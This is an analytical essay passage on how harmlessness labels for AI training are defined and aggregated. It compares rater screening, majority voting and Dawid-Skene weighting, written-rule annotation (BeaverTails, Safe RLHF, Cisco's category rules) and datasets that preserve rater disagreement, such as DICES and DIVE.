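Both OpenAI projects chose raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues gave new raters paid training, kept those who reached a minimum speed and level of agreement, and later dismissed the lowest performers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues set a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on rankings and on flagging sensitive text. They also considered how well candidates wrote replies to sensitive prompts and which cultural groups the candidates felt able to judge for.

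A cut-off like this can't distinguish a careless rater from one who disagrees. Suppose one candidate shares the researchers' standard but makes random mistakes on 20% of the items, so scores 80% and passes. Another makes no mistakes but has a different standard on 30% of the items, so scores 70% and fails. If the raters' pooled judgment is supposed to define harm, screening lets the researchers shape that definition before the rating starts. Munir and colleagues object more generally that removing divergent raters or labels raises agreement scores, which developers then mistake for data quality.

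There is little evidence in these studies that screening improved the labels. The second InstructGPT group had higher agreement than the first, although it had not taken the screening test. The two groups may have labeled different material, so this doesn't show that screening lowers agreement. Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding raters with poor agreement did not help their reward model. They also found that low-confidence labels were less useful than others but still worth including, whereas Anthropic had discarded its weakest preferences.

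Bai and colleagues banned a few workers for very poor work but did not screen workers by agreement. When they had workers review each other's conversations, those who raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because it was harder to choose between the responses. A strict agreement cut-off would have removed some of the workers exploring the hardest cases.

### Human labels since 2022

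Developers have long since replaced the models in these studies, so the agreement figures are mainly of historical interest. But people still produce labels. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July 2026, has a section on crowd workers, as does its card for Claude Sonnet 5. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic recruited workers through data-work platforms to choose between responses, run safety evaluations and attack the model.

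Recent agreement figures vary widely with the material being rated. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.799 for harm ratings of responses from several commercial and open models. Many of the remaining disagreements had little to do with harm. The most common was over whether a response was a complete refusal or a harmless reply that engaged with the request.

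*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a lower kappa, 0.55, for harmful versus safe on prompts drawn from cases that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. The raters used a four-point scale and agreed most at its ends. In about 40% of pairs of ratings on the same prompt, both raters chose "completely harmful" or both chose "completely safe". This fits a modest version of the claim about intuition, that people recognise flagrant harm fairly reliably but are much less consistent near the boundary.

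### When voting helps

The claim that pooling cancels mistakes has a precise form. The earlier calculation for three independent raters who are each right 90% of the time extends to any accuracy p. The majority is right with probability

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three raters judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time (0.512 + 0.384). If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority vote is right about 43% of the time, which is worse than one rater's judgment.

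| Each rater is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 15 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 55% | 57% | 65% |
| 45% | 43% | 35% |

The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if each voter is right more than half the time, and 0 if each is right less than half the time.

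Raters can easily be right less than half the time on responses that look better than they are, such as fluent but false medical advice. Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. Adding ten more workers who don't click on links would produce the same wrong label and make it look better supported.

A high average accuracy can hide this. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on seven-eighths of the responses and 10% of the time on the misleading remainder. Their overall accuracy is 80%, as in the first row of the table, but a vote of three is right only about 85% of the time instead of 90%. Accuracy never exceeds 87.5%, however many raters the developer adds, because the majority consistently gets the misleading eighth wrong.

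Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that the two conditions of most such theorems, independence and competence, are in tension. They also argue that the conclusion that huge groups are infallible depends on unjustified premises, but they defend the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable. That probably gives a developer enough reason to prefer three raters to one, but it doesn't justify treating a unanimous vote as proof.

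### Weighting raters with Dawid-Skene

Majority vote counts careful and careless raters equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to weight them without knowing the right labels. Their example was medical records, which contain measurement errors that can't always be checked against the patient's true response. The algorithm doesn't need to be given the raters' error rates either. It estimates them from its current estimates of the labels, uses them to improve those label estimates, and repeats.

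For a choice between harmful and safe, each rater has two rates. Write s for the chance that the rater calls a truly harmful response harmful, and t for the chance that the rater calls a truly safe response safe. Write π for the share of all responses that are harmful. The procedure, which *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of videos labeled for boredom and similar states, sets out in much the same way, has four steps:

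1. Make a first estimate of every label, for example from the majority vote.
2. Treat those estimates as correct, and calculate s and t for each rater and π for the whole set.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each response is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the odds that a response is harmful are

π / (1 − π) × (one factor for each rater)

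where the factor is s / (1 − t) if that rater voted "harmful" and (1 − s) / t if the rater voted "safe". When step 2 is repeated, a response that is 70% likely to be harmful counts as 0.7 of a harmful response and 0.3 of a safe one.

Suppose the algorithm has estimated that Ana is right 90% of the time on both kinds of response, and that Ben and Carl are right 60% of the time. Ana votes "harmful" and the other two vote "safe". If half of all responses are harmful, the odds of harm are 1 × 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4, or a probability of 80%, so the algorithm labels the response "harmful" despite the majority vote. If only 10% of responses are harmful, the same votes give odds of 4/9, or a probability of about 31%, and the label becomes "safe". The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024), which combines the verdicts of language models, leaves out π, the share of responses that are harmful, and so treats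 both answers as equally likely before the vote. When harm is rare, as in ordinary traffic, this version would label responses "harmful" that the full formula labels "safe".

Dawid-Skene does well in simulations. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations of raters sorting goods for price statistics. When some raters were expert, the rest were mediocre and none was hostile, Dawid-Skene recovered the true category 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more often than majority vote. The advantage grew to 8.7 to 10.8 points when raters made different kinds of error on different classes. Harm labeling probably resembles the second case, because strict raters mostly err by flagging safe responses and lenient raters by missing harmful ones. *STABLEVAL* (2026) includes simulations with strict and lenient raters, in which majority vote became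 less accurate and less stable while Dawid-Skene remained accurate and stable. Dawid-Skene also had the lowest error when up to 40% of raters were adversarial.

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true labels first and then generates votes from them, so a rater who is stricter than those labels is wrong by definition. The results are good evidence that Dawid-Skene recovers correct labels where they exist, but they can't show that a disputed joke has a correct label.

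### A consistent minority

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists the algorithm's assumptions: each rater behaves the same way throughout, raters err independently once the true label is fixed, and a response affects the vote only through its true label. Under the last assumption, an explicit death threat and a sly insinuation are equally easy to recognise if both are truly harmful. In practice, people disagree far more about whether some responses are harmful than others.

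These assumptions matter most when a few raters disagree with the rest for a reason. Suppose ten people label 1,000 responses. They all agree that 100 are harmful and 800 are safe. The other 100 are jokes about a religious minority, which seven people always call safe and the same three always call harmful. If Dawid-Skene starts from the majority vote, it settles on "safe" for all 100 jokes. It then treats the three raters' "harmful" labels as errors, despite their consistency, and gives each of them a false-alarm rate of 11% (100 out of 900).

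The votes contain strong evidence against that result. If the three raters made independent mistakes 11% of the time, all three should flag the same safe response about once in 900, but here they do so 100 times. A developer could look for such patterns, but the standard algorithm doesn't check for them. A developer who found the pattern would still have to learn why the three agreed. They might belong to the group that the jokes are about, or have misread the instructions in the same way.

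The algorithm gives more weight to raters whose votes help predict each other's, so it could have chosen the three's label if the other seven had voted almost at random. But when the majority is consistent too, its label wins. Munir and colleagues argue that the majority's perspective is typically Western, white and male, and that it overwrites the experience of marginalised groups.

### The defenders' reply

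A practical defence is that every statistical model simplifies. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) concedes that Dawid-Skene is a simplified version of reality, but notes that it has proved very useful and has been widely relied on since it appeared. This defence is persuasive where raters' errors are mostly lapses of attention, but less so for the jokes, because there the simplification determines which raters are deemed right.

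A more ambitious defence drops the assumption that there is a right answer for raters to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that jury theorems assume one option is objectively correct, and contrast this with a purely procedural view of democracy, which values the vote as a fair way to settle a question. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, with two options, majority vote is the only rule that treats all voters equally, favours neither option and always lets one changed vote break a tie. On the procedural view, the three raters who were outvoted made no mistake.

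This reply is coherent, but a developer who adopts it can no longer justify using Dawid-Skene, which treats voters unequally because some are more often right. The jury theorem no longer supports the label either, because it assumes that one answer is correct, and on this view none is. Developers also may not want a rule that favours neither option, since letting through instructions for a poison is much worse than blocking a recipe.

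Defenders of this view can still use some of the statistics of rater error if they define a harmful response as one that most people in some large population would judge harmful. A small panel can then be wrong, because it may not match the population, and adding raters helps in the same way as enlarging an opinion poll, though very slowly on close cases. If 55% of the population would call a response harmful, the majority of a three-person panel will agree only 57% of the time, and it takes about 160 raters to raise that to 90%. With the small panels that developers use, the label on such a response is mostly luck, even under this definition.

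Someone also has to choose whose judgments to pool. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, and did not claim that this group was the right source. They also doubted that the average preference was always the right target. They suggested that when text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to raters from that group. But a developer who does so has to decide in advance which groups a response affects and how much extra weight to give their raters, and pooling judgments can't settle either question.

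## The view that a written rule defines harmlessness

A developer can openly decide whose judgment counts by writing down what raters must treat as harmful. A response is then harmful if it breaks the written rule, and a label is correct if it applies the rule properly. Raters' own opinions of the response don't affect whether the label is correct, so most raters can be wrong. When two raters disagree, either one of them has made a mistake or the rule doesn't settle the case. In principle, the developer can find out which by rereading the rule.

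This view appeals to anyone who has to defend a label, because a developer with a written rule can cite the clause that decided the case instead of only reporting how raters voted.

### Asking raters for an opinion or a ruling

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish two ways to instruct raters. In descriptive annotation, raters give their personal views and researchers record the differences, as in a survey. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs this method. In prescriptive annotation, which a platform needs to enforce a content policy, raters must set their own views aside and apply one belief that the guidelines spell out.

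A labeling project can try to record the range of raters' opinions or to apply one consistent standard. Röttger and colleagues don't think either aim is better in general, but they warn projects to choose one deliberately, because otherwise the labels do neither. Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness data probably has this problem, because workers largely decided for themselves what "harmful" meant and training then combined their choices into one score.

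The choice also changes what disagreement means. If a developer asked raters for their opinions, a split vote may reflect a real difference of belief or a rater's mistake, and the developer can't tell which from the votes alone. If the developer asked raters to apply guidelines, a split means either that raters misapplied them, so the developer should correct the labels or retrain the raters, or that the guidelines were inadequate and need rewriting. Agreement is therefore a useful but noisy measure of quality in a prescriptive project, while low agreement in a descriptive project may only show that people see the subject differently.

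To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The other two said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, one using detailed guidelines and the other using only a short definition.

| Instructions | Percent agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
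|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines removed about three-quarters of the disagreement. These figures imply that the rarer label received about a fifth of the votes in the first two groups and slightly less in the third, so a more even split between the labels doesn't explain the higher kappa. Raters given the short definition knew they were supposed to apply a standard, but they agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their own opinions, and disagreement in both groups tended to fall on the same posts. Telling raters that a standard exists evidently does little to increase agreement unless the standard is detailed enough to decide cases.

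Even long guidelines leave gaps, which raters fill with their own judgment. Röttger and colleagues point out that extensive legal definitions of hate speech still leave room for interpretation. They also cite research in which more targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but didn't eliminate it.

A label also usually doesn't show which part of the rule the rater applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording the relevant guideline with each label, and finds that almost no earlier project had done so. If correctness means applying the rule, this record is important because a rater can misread the rule and still choose the right label. For example, two raters might both mark a message harmful, one as a threat and the other as a slur, and their labels would still count as agreement even if the message contained no slur.

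### BeaverTails and Safe RLHF

Researchers at Peking University used the prescriptive approach to label more than 330,000 question-and-answer pairs for the *BeaverTails* dataset (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They defined 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, self-harm and animal abuse, and counted a pair as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Raters judged the question and answer together, so a pair with a dangerous question counted as safe if the answer removed the danger.

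The first attempt failed, and the researchers rejected every batch of labels for two weeks. Raters had to decide whether each pair was safe and rank the answers in a single step. Raters and researchers disagreed about whether being incorrect made an answer harmful, and about how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control and the legalization of marijuana.

Ji and colleagues then split the task into two stages. Raters first checked each pair against the 14 categories to determine whether it was safe. Then they ranked several answers to the same question, once by harmlessness and once by helpfulness. The harmlessness ranking had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one. Ji and colleagues report that the new procedure raised agreement in their quality checks by about 15%.

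The data-labeling company AIJet supplied about 70 raters, chosen from about 200 candidates. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. AIJet's inspectors reviewed the raters' work. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Ji and colleagues didn't aim for 100%, partly because they thought it unrealistic and partly because it might have put more of their own biases into the data.

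Supporters of written rules would predict this improvement, and Ji and colleagues credit much of it to breaking their standard into yes-or-no questions. But the researchers also discussed raters' questions with AIJet almost daily for much of this time. Some of the improvement may have come from raters learning which answers the researchers preferred, including on points the written rules didn't cover.

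Raters agreed with each other less often. In the larger release of the dataset, where an average of 3.34 raters labeled each pair, they agreed on 81.7% of the safe-or-unsafe labels and 60.9% of the judgments about which answer was less harmful.

The 81.7% is compatible with the 88–92% because the two figures measure different things. The 88–92% comes from the quality checks and measures how often raters' labels matched the researchers' own reading of the rules. The 81.7% measures how often raters agreed with each other, and either rater can depart from that reading. As in the earlier calculation, two raters who each match the researchers' reading 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree with each other 82% of the time. That is almost exactly the reported figure, although the closeness may be partly luck, since the quality checks may also have covered rankings.

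The two kinds of agreement can also diverge in the opposite direction. If all the raters had misread a rule in the same way, they would have agreed with each other perfectly while the researchers rejected every batch. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, but when a project defines correctness by a rule, agreement with the people who wrote the rule is better evidence of validity, provided they apply it consistently.

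The 60.9% agreement on comparisons is low, since guessing would give about 50%. Corrected for chance, it is roughly 0.22, compared with about 0.63 for the safe-or-unsafe labels. This is surprising because comparing two answers doesn't require a rater to decide where harm begins. However, the first stage had already used the 14 categories to separate safe answers from unsafe ones, and the written rule gave much less guidance for comparing two answers in the same group. Raters had only vaguer advice, such as preferring the answer with more objective evidence or less legal risk, and for the hardest comparisons the instructions were to use their best judgment.

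Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used the same two-stage procedure to train a model. They also had raters give a single preference that combined helpfulness and safety. Raters agreed with each other 61.7% of the time on this combined preference, compared with 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately. The researchers' approval of the labels also dropped from at least 90% to below 80% when the judgments were combined. Combining them therefore caused part of the disagreement, although separating them raised agreement on safety by only about five points.

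The two stages also solve a problem with training on comparisons. Scores learned only from comparisons have no zero point at which harm begins. Dai and colleagues trained what they call a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores, on comparisons and safety labels together. Write a for the cost of the response that raters found more harmful and b for the cost of the other. Write s for the safety label, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. The loss for one pair is

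loss = −log σ(a − b) − log σ(sₐ × a) − log σ(s_b × b)

The first term is the usual comparison loss. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. If raters label both responses harmful and the model gives them costs of 3 and 1, the loss is about 0.49. If the model gives them costs of −1 and −3, the comparison term stays the same, because the difference is still 2, but the total loss rises to about 4.49.

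Dai and colleagues then trained a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a set limit. The zero point came from how raters applied the 14 categories, so those categories determined which responses the training penalized as harmful.

### Model raters that apply written rules

Moderation rules can be very long. Röttger and colleagues mention leaked Facebook guidelines that ran to 300 pages. People can't keep so many exceptions in mind, but a language model can process the relevant document again for every response. Developers therefore use model raters to apply rules, and some first break the rules into small questions.

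*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes how OpenAI used written rules to define harmlessness. The rules are built from propositions, which are statements that are true or false of a response, such as that it contains judgmental language criticizing the user's request. The rules use these propositions to rank responses as ideal, less good or unacceptable. A model rater receives a description of the policy and answers yes or no to each proposition, and its probability of "yes" becomes an input to the reward used in training. The rater does not decide whether a response is harmful overall, because the researchers decided that when they wrote the rules.

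Narrow questions reduce the rater's discretion but don't remove it. The OpenAI researchers found that the choice of model rater mattered a great deal and that they had to revise the prompts repeatedly. They chose a model trained only to be helpful because it labeled disallowed content more precisely.

*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) reports another problem when a rule is irrelevant to the response. The researchers had a Llama model judge whether responses followed each of many rules, so it might have to apply a rule about protecting animals to a conversation about cybercrime. Neither "yes" nor "no" makes much sense in that case, and the model gives both a low probability. If it gives "yes" 3% and "no" 2%, comparing only those two answers produces a misleading score of 60% in favor of "yes". The researchers instead subtracted the probability of "no" from that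 of "yes", which here gives 1%, close to neutral.

There is also some evidence that written guidance brings model raters' scores closer to people's. *SAVeR²* (2026) found that a model rater's safety scores differed less from human scores when it was given explicit scoring criteria.

### Cisco's category rules

The most detailed test of this approach is Berlin and Swanda's *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), which replaces the usual paragraph-long definition of each kind of harm with a much longer document. Berlin and Swanda work at Cisco AI Defense, which builds moderation tools for customers, so they have a commercial interest in showing that models can label well.

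Their rule for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. A conversation counts as harassment only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behavior such as threats or sustained abuse. The document also contains worked examples, rulings on past disputes and an instruction on how readily to flag doubtful cases. Raters give two labels, one for what the user was trying to do and one for whether harmful material appeared. A request for a defamatory message about a coworker therefore counts as harmful intent even if the assistant refuses. BeaverTails uses a single label for the question and answer together, which can't record both facts.

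Berlin and Swanda use disagreements to find gaps in the rule and don't settle them by vote. Models from different companies label the same conversations. When two of them disagree, an AI system traces the dispute to a section of the written rule and drafts a change. A person accepts, edits or rejects the draft, and the models label the conversations again to check that the change settled the dispute without creating new ones. Each accepted change then applies to later cases.

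To compare people with models, Berlin and Swanda had four people label 392 conversations based on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. They gave the same full rules to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The table shows how often three of the four people (always the same three) were not unanimous about the user's intent, and how often the three models were not.

| Split votes per 1,000 conversations | Three people | Three models |
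|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The gap for harassment is tiny, about 17 conversations against 15. For non-violent crime it is about 118 against 33, but most of those 118 may come from a single question. One request was for help downloading a copyrighted film for free, and Berlin and Swanda note 100 similar cases. The rule lists piracy by name, yet three of the four people did not flag the request. Berlin and Swanda suggest that those three didn't think of piracy as a real crime. If people split the same way on most of the similar requests, the 301 mainly measures one difference of opinion repeated many times in the benchmark, and is weak evidence of how carefully people read rules in general.

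Three of the four people let the piracy request through, so it is harmless if pooled judgment defines harm, but those three were wrong if the written rule defines it.

Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which the majority of people and the majority of models disagreed about intent. Some people treated the categories as mutually exclusive, so they marked a request as financial harm but not also as a non-violent crime. Others reacted to alarming language without checking the rule's requirements, for instance labeling a death threat as harassment although it had no identifiable target. Better training would probably reduce these mistakes, but Berlin and Swanda argue that retraining people after every revision of the rules would cost too much, whereas a model can use the current version each time.

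The wording of the rule affected the labels even more than the choice of rater did. Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label the same conversations using several definitions, four of them published by other organizations. For non-violent crime, definitions from any two sources produced different labels for 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations. By comparison, the split votes in the table imply that two people applying the same long rule disagreed on about 200 per 1,000 on average, and two models on about 56. Better consistency under one rule is useful, but adopting another organization's definition can change far more labels.

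On ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, the long rules reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. The largest reduction was for harassment, where GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 disagreed about intent on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with a short definition and on 0.4 with the long rule. So few disagreements remained that the exact ratio isn't reliable, but disagreement clearly fell.

Fewer disagreements don't necessarily mean better labels, though. The long rules exclude a lot of material that short definitions leave open, such as abuse aimed at an AI or at fictional characters. Under the harassment rule, raters should also flag a conversation only when every requirement is "unambiguously present". Raters who flag fewer conversations have fewer chances to disagree, and a rule under which nothing counted as harassment would produce perfect agreement. Some of the reduction in disagreement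 probably comes from narrowing the definition. That is a choice about what to count as harm, and it may be the right one for a product whose customers dislike false alarms.

Smaller models were generally less reliable. In 93% of the disagreements between GPT-5.4 Nano and Opus 4.6, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus didn't, usually because Nano reacted to harmful words and ignored the exceptions. But when Berlin and Swanda tested the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard under the long rules, it disagreed with Opus 4.6 on between 0.9 and 2.9 conversations per 1,000, within or near the range of the much larger models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025 to apply whatever written policy a developer gives it, so a developer can change the policy without training a new classifier.

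The three largest models still disagreed 191 times. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these cases by hand and found that most were ambiguous, with each model relying on a different part of the same document. One user asked how people smoke methamphetamine. Under the rule, a question about how people pirate software is a request for information, but it's unclear whether the same reasoning applies to a dangerous drug. Another user wanted to build a botnet (a network of remotely controlled computers) on their own machines "for learning" and make it as hard to detect as possible. Opus 4.6 labeled the intent harmless, and the other five models labeled it harmful.

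Berlin and Swanda call the botnet case ambiguous despite the five-to-one vote, consistent with their position that votes don't decide correctness. They found that people could settle such cases only by relying on their own assumption about how suspicious to be of users. They had tried to write that assumption into the rules by setting a level of caution for each category, but different models interpreted the same level differently. A developer can add a ruling for every dispute, but the next unforeseen case will again depend partly on how much the rater trusts the user.

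### Inferring the rule that a rater follows

A split vote doesn't show what raters disagree about. Developers can ask raters for their reasons, but this is expensive, and people and models often explain their own decisions inaccurately. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to infer a rater's rule from the labels alone.

The method first identifies which of several hundred concepts, such as ammunition or a particular drug, appear in each text. It then looks for a short combination of concepts that predicts one rater's labels. The result looks like a written rule, such as "a text is unsafe if it contains both A and B, or if it contains C." On BeaverTails conversations about drugs and weapons, these rules predicted the labels of five model raters with 71% to 83% accuracy.

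To check whether the method could recover a known difference, Oesterling and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. As expected, the rule inferred for the first copy relied on drug-related concepts, and the rule for the second relied on weapons. In a harder test, they edited texts to remove the concepts the inferred rule relied on. The raters often changed their labels from unsafe to safe, which suggests that the method had found some of what drove their decisions. A few edits only added a disclaimer that the text was fictional, so not every changed label is good evidence.

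Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to people, using DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. They inferred a rule from each person's ratings and compared it with one inferred from safety experts' labels. Some people marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. These raters had apparently misunderstood the task, which clearer instructions could fix.

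Other disagreements pointed to gaps in the policy. Some raters thought a reply was unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting to what the user said. Others thought it was unsafe to ask a follow-up question that kept a harmful conversation going. The experts had labeled these replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think the raters had a reasonable point, because the policy didn't make clear whether changing the subject was enough.

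An inferred rule is best treated as a hypothesis, because each person in DICES supplied only 350 labels, and quite different combinations of concepts can fit that many labels almost equally well. A developer would need to read the conversations, and perhaps ask the raters, before rewriting the policy.

Oesterling and colleagues trace some disagreement to differences in raters' values, as well as to mistakes and gaps in the rule. They admit that differences in values are often hard to separate from ambiguity. For example, whoever clarifies whether changing the subject is an adequate reply to a bigoted remark has to decide how much an assistant owes the people the remark insults. The new wording may make the labels agree even though the raters still disagree about the answer.

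### Whether agreement shows that the rule is right

Models may agree because they were trained on similar data, in which case their agreement is little evidence about the rule. Berlin and Swanda therefore require models from different companies, and they acknowledge that models of the same generation may still share biases. Their six models came from three companies.

Shared training can't explain all of the agreement between the models, because the same models disagreed much more when they had only a short definition. The longer document must have changed their labels. In the other study, GPT-4o treated weapons as safe, which also shows that a model can follow a rule it would not otherwise apply. But neither result rules out errors that all the models share. The Cisco procedure looks for gaps where models disagree, so it will miss any clause that they all misread in the same way. This is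 a realistic worry, because in BabelSafe people who judged by the same rule sometimes didn't support labels on which nearly all the models had agreed. A more demanding test would use many clauses that contradict the models' usual answers and check whether the models still apply them.

A rule can be mistaken even if every rater applies it perfectly. The BeaverTails instructions classify encouraging users to take part in demonstrations as violence and incitement. They also treat strong opinions on subjects such as the US president, the Chinese government and eating dog meat as unsafe. A rater who follows the instructions will label a reply that encourages a user to join a peaceful march as harmful, and the label will be correct by the project's standard. Even 100% agreement would show only that raters had understood the instructions.

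Defenders of written rules can answer that they never promised more than this. For a company enforcing its own policy, "harmful" may simply mean "against the policy", and critics who dislike the policy can argue with the people who wrote it. Röttger and colleagues consider it a major advantage that readers can examine and challenge a written belief, because they can't easily see the assumptions behind a set of votes. Ji and colleagues published their instructions, which is how outsiders know about the entry on demonstrations. Berlin and Swanda have not released their category rules, because the documents describe harmful behavior in detail and could help attackers. The precaution is understandable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the rules behind the labels.

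In practice, rule writers also rely on people's judgments to decide whether a rule is any good. The first version of Cisco's harassment rule excluded political criticism of public figures. When Berlin and Swanda compared its results with human labels, the rule had missed 26 conversations, including 17 requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians. All four human raters had labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment. If the rule defined harassment, those raters were wrong. But Berlin and Swanda revised the rule, and they reported as an improvement that the later version missed 48% of the conversations that people called harassment, down from 65%. (The individual changes came from disagreements between models on other data.)

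Berlin and Swanda treated piracy the opposite way. Three of the four people departed from the rule, but Berlin and Swanda kept the rule and counted those people as mistaken. Both decisions may be right, since fabricated defamation is a plausible form of harassment and piracy is illegal in most places. But they couldn't have used the written rules to decide when to correct the raters and when to correct the rule. For that they needed an opinion about what harassment and crime are that didn't come from the document they were testing.

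A rater may think the BeaverTails entry on demonstrations is wrong even though they understand it and its wording has no gap. The project can record this objection only as an incorrect label, and has no record of it if the rater follows the instructions.

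## The view that disagreement belongs in the label

Supporters of a third view would keep that rater's objection in the data. They argue that people with different values and experiences notice different harms, so a label should record how raters split and, if possible, who was on each side. They say a single verdict mostly reflects which kind of person made up most of the rater pool.

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) describe a conversation in which a user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user got back. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that a history of racist violence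 made Black raters more sensitive to the reference.

Most projects would have had about three people rate the conversation. A majority would have called it unsafe about 30% of the time if those three came from a population that judged like the White raters, and about 78% of the time if they came from one that judged like the Black raters.

Hiring more raters doesn't solve this problem unless the mix also changes. If 10% of a large pool judged like the Black raters and the rest like the White raters, about 39% would call the conversation unsafe, so a larger panel would label it "safe" more reliably.

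Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, add that majority labels can contradict each other even when every rater is consistent. Suppose different panels label two posts that contain the same phrase. If most people on the first panel find the phrase offensive and most on the second don't, a model will learn from one post that the phrase is hateful and from the other that it isn't. The individual votes would have shown a stable difference between raters.

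### DICES and its successors

Researchers need far more than three votes per item to study such differences. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) took conversations from the same collection Google had used for LaMDA's safety labels. The part that Oesterling and colleagues analyzed has 350 conversations and 123 raters, all in the United States. The other part has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India.

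Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, which left the 104 in the example above. Homan and colleagues explain that one warning sign was an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters, although someone also inspected each flagged rater's answers before excluding them. Even a project designed to preserve disagreement therefore had to decide whether raters who disagreed were being careless.

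The raters answered 16 questions about each of the 350 conversations, and a "yes" to any of them counted as "unsafe". The questions covered political opinions and product endorsements as well as hatred and danger, so some of the disagreements were not about harm in the ordinary sense.

In-house safety experts also labeled the 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. These experts also write the guidelines for raters, so the crowd probably missed many violations if a written rule defines harm. But if disagreement belongs in the label, the experts are one more group with its own outlook.

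The lynching example is more dramatic than the overall pattern. When Homan and colleagues analyzed both parts of DICES, they found no clear effect of race or gender alone once they had accounted for raters' other characteristics, but combinations of the two mattered more. They estimate that East Asian women were about 54% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem. However, the data include only 24 East Asian raters, men and women together, so a few individuals could have considerably influenced that group's estimate.

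In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to generated images. Their dataset, DIVE, has 1,000 prompt-image pairs with about 32 ratings each. The 637 raters came in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Overall reliability was only 0.24, partly because the researchers had deliberately favored images on which trained policy raters had disagreed.

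The differences between broad groups were small. A randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest compared with the oldest. All three probabilities moved closer to 0.50 when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image.

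As in DICES, narrower groups were more distinctive. Rastogi and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. The youngest raters as a whole scored 1.04, but young Black raters scored 1.39.

Small average differences can still change some labels. In simulated five-person panels, Black, Latino and South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 images that the remaining raters would probably have passed, or about 6% of the 450 images in the "bias" category.

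Rastogi and colleagues also report that policy raters and automatic classifiers missed many bias problems that the diverse raters noticed. They took the higher of each person's two scores (harm to oneself and harm to others), then the most common result across raters. Taking the higher score makes a harmful verdict more likely, and taking the most common result produces another consensus label. The comparison therefore shows that two pools reached different verdicts. Using the diverse pool as the reference assumes that its verdict should count.

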